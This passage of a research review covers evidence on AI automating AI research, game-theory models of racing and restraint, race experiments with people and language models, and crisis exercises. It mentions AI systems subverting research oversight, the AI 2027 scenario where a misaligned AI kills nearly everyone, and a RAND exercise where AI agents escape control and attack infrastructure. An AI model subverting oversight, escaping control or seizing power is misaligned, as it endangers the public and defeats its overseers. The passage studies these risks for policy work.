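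Companies share such information voluntarily. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists several reasons why the results are patchy. Collecting good data costs money, and details of how a company uses its models may help competitors. Companies may also choose figures that support the story they want to tell investors. Rapid automation makes an AI company look valuable, but it can also attract regulation or trigger the company's own safety rules.

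Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

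If a threshold is two, calling 1.97 "less than two" gives readers a different impression from calling it "about two", though both are accurate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic has since said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

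Anthropic had even less evidence for an earlier judgement. In February 2026, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion might still have been correct.

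### Why experts read the same record differently

Full disclosure by AI companies would not end the disagreement. At the CSET workshop in July 2025, researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society often talked past one another because they expected automation to proceed in different ways. Toner and colleagues describe four of these views, and the last column of the table lists what would eventually appear in company records if each were right.

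| Model | How AI research develops | What company records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more of the work, and each gain speeds up the next | Progress keeps accelerating as people's share of the work falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more of the work, but further gains need too much research | AI does ever more of the work while progress levels off |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks but cannot do others | People spend nearly all their time on the same few tasks, which limit the pace |
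| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do | People keep moving to tasks that did not exist before |

A year in which AI wrote most of the code and progress doubled is consistent with all four. People on each side can also explain away evidence against their view. When AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software that engineers would soon improve. When AI takes over more tasks, those who expect fast progress think the rest will follow. Sceptics reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so success with them only brings the next obstacle closer. A bottleneck that hasn't appeared may not exist, or may not have started to matter yet.

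### Indicators that would settle more

Better data could still rule out some of these possibilities. Toner and colleagues recommend measuring how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. This tracks progress more directly than counting lines of code, which measures only activity. If companies also recorded the labour and compute that went into each improvement, researchers could estimate the returns to research effort without using published papers as a stand-in, which would help them tell whether progress is likely to fizzle out or lead to an intelligence explosion.

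Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics and warn that none is reliable alone. A record of how researchers spend their time would help to distinguish between the Amdahl's law model and the expanding pie. The number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to computers instead of people would show whether AI is replacing staff or only assisting them. Companies could also run trials that randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI. These trials would avoid the guesswork of staff polls but take much more effort.

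Several of the measures concern what the paper calls the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Companies could record which important decisions they leave to AI, what their agents have permission to do, and how often an AI system tries to subvert the research. When they find a serious defect, they could also check who or what had reviewed the work. A rise in defects would be more worrying if AI was also making more high-stakes decisions. Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, the paper suggests that companies report it confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

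Bodkin and colleagues object that many such measures reveal a problem only after it has happened, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of automation, on its own published measures, would lead it to impose limits. They propose *comprehension audits*, in which researchers explain a piece of work to independent auditors without help from AI. If nobody on the team understood an essential part, the team would have to stop that work until somebody did.

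## Game theory of racing and restraint

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to mean that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same. This could explain why companies would race towards a catastrophe in which everyone loses.

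Game theorists look for equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Some models of the AI race have an equilibrium in which everyone holds back, some have one in which everyone races, and many have both.

### Whether self-interest is enough

On the most optimistic view, self-interest is enough to prevent a catastrophe. Even a selfish company or state does not want to be destroyed, so a large enough danger should deter it without a treaty. The usual reply is that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building AI whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be very unstable because each side would be tempted to break it to reach superintelligence first.

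*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post that quotes Aschenbrenner, uses a simple model to show that the answer depends on the odds of disaster. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a side, losing is worth −1, and a disaster is worth −9 to each. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. The table shows one side's average payoff.

| Who builds | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
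|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0 |
| This side only | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both sides | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| The rival only | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% chance of disaster, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because building alone is worth −1 and a mutual pause is worth 0. But if the rival builds, building is still better than losing. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It has two equilibria, one where both sides pause and one where both build. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 10%. If a disaster were only as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 50%.

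In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break an agreement as long as it believes the other is keeping it, so the difficulty is giving each side enough assurance that the other will comply. Without that assurance, self-interest would lead a side to pause only if pausing were better even when the rival builds. That never happens in this model unless disaster is certain, because the rival's AI is just as dangerous whether or not anyone competes with it.

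The result changes if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, as the post's author notes in a comment. Suppose each side's system has an independent 20% chance of doing so. If both sides build, the chance of disaster is 36% and the average payoff falls to −3.24. Pausing while the rival builds is still worth −2.6, so each side would pause whatever the other did. The optimistic view is therefore most plausible if every additional project adds its own danger.

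### How a close race erodes safety

Developers choose how carefully to build as well as whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how carefully to build. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. That team then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

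Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Because enmity measures how bad losing is compared with disaster, a team can have low enmity either because it likes its rivals or because it is terrified of extinction.

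Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can let it win and expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply if *se* is greater than Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it chooses:

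**s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1**

The table shows the result for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Second team's payoff, whether it overtakes or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so the rise in risk from 0% to 80% comes entirely from changes in the teams' attitude to defeat.

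Knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ (mu), so that a high μ makes skill matter more than cutting safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk of disaster is 0% if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows nothing stays safe because cutting safety would definitely increase the danger but only slightly improve its chance of winning. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind knows it must cut safety to stay ahead. A leader with a large lead is under less pressure to do so, but it would have been fully safe without the information.

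Public information is sometimes safer than private information. If μ and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when they know no one's capability, including their own.

More competitors usually raise the risk. In the example with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% under complete ignorance and from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

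Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can help in some circumstances.

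### The unilateralist's curse

Even without rivalry, having many developers can lead to disaster, because it takes only one to run a dangerous system. Suppose that an AI system is too dangerous to run, and that each of ten well-meaning developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one runs it. With 20 developers, that chance rises to about 64%.

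Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if altruistic agents each act on their own judgement, somebody will take a risky step more often than is best for everyone. They call this the *unilateralist's curse* and propose a principle of conformity that would discourage anyone from acting alone.

The curse is weaker if developers reason carefully. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the central result assumes that agents are not fully rational. A rational developer would realise that its decision matters only if the other nine have held back, and would treat their restraint as evidence of danger. The 40% figure also assumes that the developers err independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty safety test, the chance of disaster would be 5%.

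Conformity can also do harm, since the group may be wrong and the lone developer right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The case for conformity is strongest when acting by mistake would be irreversible, because a group that waited too long could still decide to act.

### Trust and transparency

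In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms, each of which advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends at the point where a little more progress by one firm alone would raise its profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster it would add. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue. Competition may still take the technology further than a monopolist would, but not past this point.

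Stopping is riskier when a rival is slow to notice, because the firm that stops loses ground while the rival keeps racing and the danger continues. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the model's unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. Racing carries a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. Both firms would be better off if they stopped at once. But if it took more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival had stopped, racing until disaster would also be an equilibrium.

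In that example, each firm knows that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. The table uses the same numbers but assumes that each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | They either stop at once or race until disaster |
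| 7 to 28 months | They race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | They may stop, and faster detection makes an endless race less likely |

As transparency improves, mutual restraint therefore becomes harder to achieve before it becomes easier. Two rational firms could agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to continue until it had proof that the other had stopped. If proof takes years to arrive, waiting for it is dangerous, so both firms can be willing to stop as agreed. Faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, and eventually neither firm will stop without proof. With even faster detection, a firm can be willing to stop first because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

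Even with instant detection, firms need some trust in each other to stop racing. In this example, if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 5%, both race until disaster, however transparent they are. At 8%, two rational firms still have up to a 30% chance of never stopping, even if detection is instant.

These results are consistent with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who studied a different kind of information. In their model, teams learn how close their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. An inspection scheme that reported only whether a company had stopped might reassure its rivals without revealing how close the race was.

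In the model, stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider technology that remains dangerous after development ends, and find that a higher existing risk can then prolong the race, because a firm that is already likely to lose its future profits has less to lose from taking more risk. Suppose that another year of progress would raise profits by 20% and add 6 percentage points to the yearly risk, and that the firm discounts future profits at 10% a year. If the existing risk is 10% a year, the extra risk costs the firm 6/(10 + 10), or 30%, of the value of its future profits. This is more than the 20% gain, so the firm stops. If the existing risk is 50%, the cost is only 6/(10 + 50), or 10%, so the firm continues.

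### When profit-seeking firms pace themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so the firms can avoid all risk by matching its pace.

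Suppose again that full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 25%. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and the risk jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm gets ahead of it. Which equilibria exist then depends on that level of risk:

- Below 12.5% a year, the firms race.
- Between 12.5% and 25%, they may either race or pace themselves.
- Above 25%, they pace themselves.

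If both firms race, each one's profits grow by an extra 12.5 percentage points a year, half the difference between 50% and 25%. A risk below 12.5% does not outweigh that extra growth. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 25 points of growth, half of its full 50%, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 25%. If the risk is between 12.5% and 25%, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither wants to do it alone, as in a stag hunt.

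Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2.5% and 5%. Funding safety research could therefore reduce the risk both by making AI safer at a given level of capability and by making restraint easier.

In the middle range, firms can sustain cooperation by threatening to race forever if the other stops pacing itself. This only works if each firm can detect a breakaway soon enough, and it may not, because AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. If pacing to allow for safety research halves a firm's speed, a firm that secretly raced for eight months would gain a lead equal to four months of full-speed progress.

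The firms can tolerate more secrecy when racing is more dangerous. If they discount future profits at 30% a year and racing carries a 14% yearly risk, they can sustain pacing only if models stay hidden for less than about eight months. At a 20% risk, the limit is about four and a half years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by tracking internal models. Such monitoring would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, however briefly models stay hidden.

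### The suicide region

In all of Fudenberg and Koh's main results, a greater danger makes restraint easier. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster may make no difference to the decision to deploy. In Tan's model, two players are close to deploying an AGI system worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. The system is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

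**Deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**Letting the rival deploy = −(1 − π)D**

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. Deploying has an expected payoff of 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, while letting the rival deploy is worth −200. A rational player therefore deploys despite expecting a loss. Tan calls the range of values for which this happens the *suicide region*. Here it covers any *V* between 12.5 and 262.5. If the disaster were twice as bad, the upper limit would rise to 512.5 and the lower one would stay the same.

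The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival would wait, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −200, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can avoid war if its enemy does too. He defends the assumption by saying that he is studying a race that has already begun, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The harm from a disaster also cancels out in a stag hunt once the rival is certain to build. Tan's model therefore explains why a race is hard to leave, but it does not show that the players could never have agreed to avoid it.

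A greater danger can speed up the race if each player believes it is the more careful one. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first would seem to reduce the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 if *D* is 1,000. Tan calls this perceived gain the *saviour premium*. In this example it exceeds the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even if its system had no economic value. Two rivals could both reason this way, although at least one of them would be wrong about being safer.

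Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. A regulator could make the deploying player liable for twice the disaster's cost to each player, and collect the money in advance because nobody could collect it after an extinction. He accepts that no company or state could afford this, but thinks a smaller liability would still help. The players could also agree to share the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 49% of it for the winner to deploy only when deployment was good for the two players combined. Tan expects verification to calm the early stages of a race, but warns that it could start a final sprint by showing that a rival was almost ready.

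### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance, based on expert surveys, of losing control of its AI, and that a state that pauses has none. A state that pauses can still win, because pausing in the model means developing the technology more slowly and safely.

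In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Racing is worthwhile unless a loss of control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses cuts its chance of winning to 18% but lowers the overall chance of a loss of control from 15% to about 12%. Pausing is then worthwhile only if a loss of control would be more than 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

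The table gives these thresholds under different conditions. Between the two thresholds, the states may both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other.

| Conditions | Both states race below | Both states pause above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, with twice the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence | 0.8 | 2.2 |

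States need less fear of catastrophe to pause if the prize will be shared, because defeat is then less frightening. Uncertainty has the same effect, because it makes extra speed less likely to decide who wins.

Suppose instead that the race is unequal, and the leading state has a 95% chance of winning if both states race or both pause. The leader will pause even if its rival races, because it would still have an 81% chance of winning. The trailing state can raise its chance from 5% to 19% by racing against a paused leader, and it will do so unless a loss of control is at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. A moratorium would therefore depend on persuading the trailing state.

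The exact figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the two thresholds for equal states in a winner-takes-all race would be 2.9 and 5.2. The upper threshold falls because, in this model, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. The assumption that a pause removes all danger is also optimistic, since more time does not guarantee that researchers will learn how to control superintelligence.

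### Why the models disagree

The models disagree mainly about what happens when one side holds back alone.

| Model | What happens if one side holds back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival deploys anyway, and the danger is the same | The size of the disaster does not affect the decision |
| *Racing to Ruin* | A rational rival stops when it notices | Restraint depends on trust and fast detection |
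| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The rival may pace itself or keep racing | A higher risk makes restraint easier |
| Roussel and colleagues | The cautious side may still win, and win safely | A large enough disaster makes restraint selfishly rational |

Tan's assumption fits a final sprint whose winner immediately gains control over everyone else better than it fits today's competition, in which rivals catch up within months. Several developers may therefore have dangerous systems at once, and a developer that holds back removes at least one possible source of disaster. But an intelligence explosion could make a lead of a few months decisive, which would bring the real race closer to Tan's model just as it became most dangerous. Agreements would therefore be easier to reach before an explosion than during one.

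The models also depend on what the players value. They all treat a company or state as a single rational player, but the people who make its decisions may have different interests. Roussel and colleagues note that a government facing an election may care more about the next few years than about its country's long-term survival. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether a decision-maker dies of ageing or lives almost forever.

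Even if researchers knew every payoff, they often could not predict the outcome. In a stag hunt, either racing or restraint can be rational, depending on what each side expects the other to do. Those expectations have to come from outside the model, and researchers can study them, for example, through laboratory experiments in which people take part in simulated races.

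## Experiments and simulations of AI races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had members of the public play a simple race game and paid them according to the result. Between June 2024 and July 2025, 340 people completed the race online in pairs. Each player acted as a company competing with the other for "technological supremacy". The race instructions did not mention AI.

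### The rules of the race

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knew which would be the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each. Unsafe also earned more points in every round. It earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

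At the end of the race, the winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

The table shows what these rules imply for a player's average earnings, in points, over nine rounds, the expected length of a race.

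| Choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Always playing Unsafe is a good strategy when the maximum risk is 10% and a disastrous one when it is 90%. But even when the maximum is 90%, a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Players are therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than their rivals, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

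### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, publishing them before they collected the data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. To measure this attitude, they asked each person beforehand to pick one of six gambles.

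Both predictions were wrong. People chose the Unsafe option about 56% of the time at either level of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum risk. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison. But its members took part later, and about 69% were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk. The difference was no longer significant when the analysis accounted for nationality and other personal characteristics.

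The clearest other pattern in the data was that players tended to copy their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, their odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that would raise the chance to about 65%. Players who began the race with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

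Players who fell behind also seemed to take more risks, which gave the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pattern appeared when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it met the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was not significant.

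The rules may also explain part of this pattern. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe and earn more each round without risk. A real company, however, could cause a disaster even if it lagged behind its rivals.

### Why the exploratory findings weigh less

The findings about rivals and falling behind are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them only after the planned tests had failed. When researchers try many analyses, some will look significant by chance. With 20 independent tests on pure noise, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

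The finding about rivals was also weaker in the analysis of attitudes to risk that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout the race. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move was associated with only about 1.3 times the odds of the player choosing Unsafe, just short of statistical significance. Even a strong association would not prove that one player's risk-taking caused the other's, since the rival might have been responding to the player's earlier moves. A new experiment could test this by pairing people with a computer that chose Unsafe at random.

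The game also differs from an AI race because a reckless winner risked only their own earnings, whereas an existential catastrophe would harm everyone. Players therefore lacked the strongest reason for restraint in the equilibrium models, which is that a race could destroy both sides. The experiment shows that many people will risk their own small winnings to get ahead, but not whether they would risk everyone's survival.

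### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI language models play the same game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the seven models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 54% of the time, close to the human average.

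Most of the models played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play. Human players showed all 11, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people changed their behaviour far less.

Participants changed their behaviour less in response to risk than theory predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. According to Pham and colleagues, its main version predicts Unsafe play in 98% of decisions when the maximum risk is 60%, but in only 2% when it is 90%. In the experiment, participants played Unsafe in about 56% of decisions at both risk levels. A model that identifies a sensible strategy can therefore still predict people's behaviour poorly.

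Some of the prompts Pham and colleagues gave the AI systems described the company's executive, using one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This differs from the human result because a description in a prompt works as an instruction, whereas the gambles measured an attitude people already had.

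It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better. Five of the seven were lighter, cheaper versions, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest AI systems.

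The inconsistency would still matter if leaders asked AI systems for advice during a real race. Two officials with the same facts could get opposite recommendations because they used different models, or because one had described their government as bold, perhaps without realising that this would determine the answer. Human advisers would also probably disagree with one another, which could expose a mistake, whereas many copies of one model might all recommend racing. Uniformity could help if every side relied on the same cautious model, but no side could be sure that the others would.

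### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises are more realistic than experiments but much less controlled. Players can negotiate, make threats or propose something the designers never considered.

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a structured tabletop game in 2019. Players represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each side decides how much to compete or cooperate while trying to develop AI that would radically transform the world.

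The three lead facilitators drew lessons from nearly four years of games, which began in September 2020 and took almost 200 hours to run. In their experience, races made the simulated world less stable, and good outcomes usually required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players reached international agreements but often struggled to make them last. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

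These patterns partly reflect the game's rules. Every side starts out aiming to develop transformative AI, so the game cannot show how often real governments or companies would refuse to enter the race. The lessons also come from the facilitators' observations, and facilitators who expect races to be dangerous may be more likely to notice and remember the games that went badly.

### The AI 2027 exercise

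*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in detail. In it, AI systems become better than the best human researchers at improving AI, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings. In one, the leading American developer continues to race against China, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the developer slows down and people keep control.

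The AI 2027 team also runs its scenario as a tabletop exercise. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler explains that players face the same rapid progress as in the original scenario but can reach endings it does not include. A member of the team guides the game. Players represent governments, AI companies and the AI safety community, and one plays the AI. In some versions, this player draws the AI's goals at random, so the AI may be aligned with its developers, misaligned or a mixture of the two.

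One participant played two variants with opposite results. In the first, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected in reality. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, while everyone else behaved as the players expected. China had much less leverage over AI development than the United States, and the AIs won easily.

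A single game of each variant is very weak evidence about how often a pause would work. The contrast between the games suggests a testable hypothesis that concern about AI reduces the risk only if the people who are concerned have enough power over the leading developers. The exercise provides no evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen by 2027, because the designers built that speed into the game.

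### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has held many more of these exercises. Rich Girven of RAND says his team ran 52 exercises in a single year, based on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations.

The exercises use a platform called Infinite Potential and last two hours. Typically, 10 to 16 people play members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The group responds to a crisis, learns how it has developed and then advises the president on what to do next.

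*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race with China. Intelligence agencies first report that China has launched a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players had to judge whether each claim was technically credible. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and they also considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

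The players disagreed about how to treat China. Those who thought falling behind was a greater danger than AI itself wanted to speed up American progress or hold China's back. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players took aggressive measures more seriously if they believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Such measures could make a crisis between the two countries more dangerous.

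In another scenario, the danger came from AI agents that had escaped human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of the exercise with 50 players in total, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power systems and water supplies that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

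Before the players knew this, their advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down computer networks before it could spread further. Because the government could hardly do both, players in every run wanted it to become better at identifying the source of an attack. They also named steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

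RAND's designers wrote both stages of the crisis in advance, and nobody played the Chinese government in these exercises. The exercises therefore cannot show whether China would accept an offer to cooperate, or whether a different first decision would have prevented the second stage. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised the loss of control, and say it is unclear how such a crisis would really unfold. RAND wanted to find out what information, abilities and plans the US government would lack in a crisis, which does not require an accurate forecast.

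### From games to real companies and states

A single exercise can reveal a gap in a government's plans. If former officials cannot work out how to shut down infected machines, the real government may have the same problem. But exercises cannot show how likely the crisis is, however many are run, because the designers decided that it would happen. The share of games that end in disaster is also a poor estimate of the real risk unless the rules and players closely resemble the real world.

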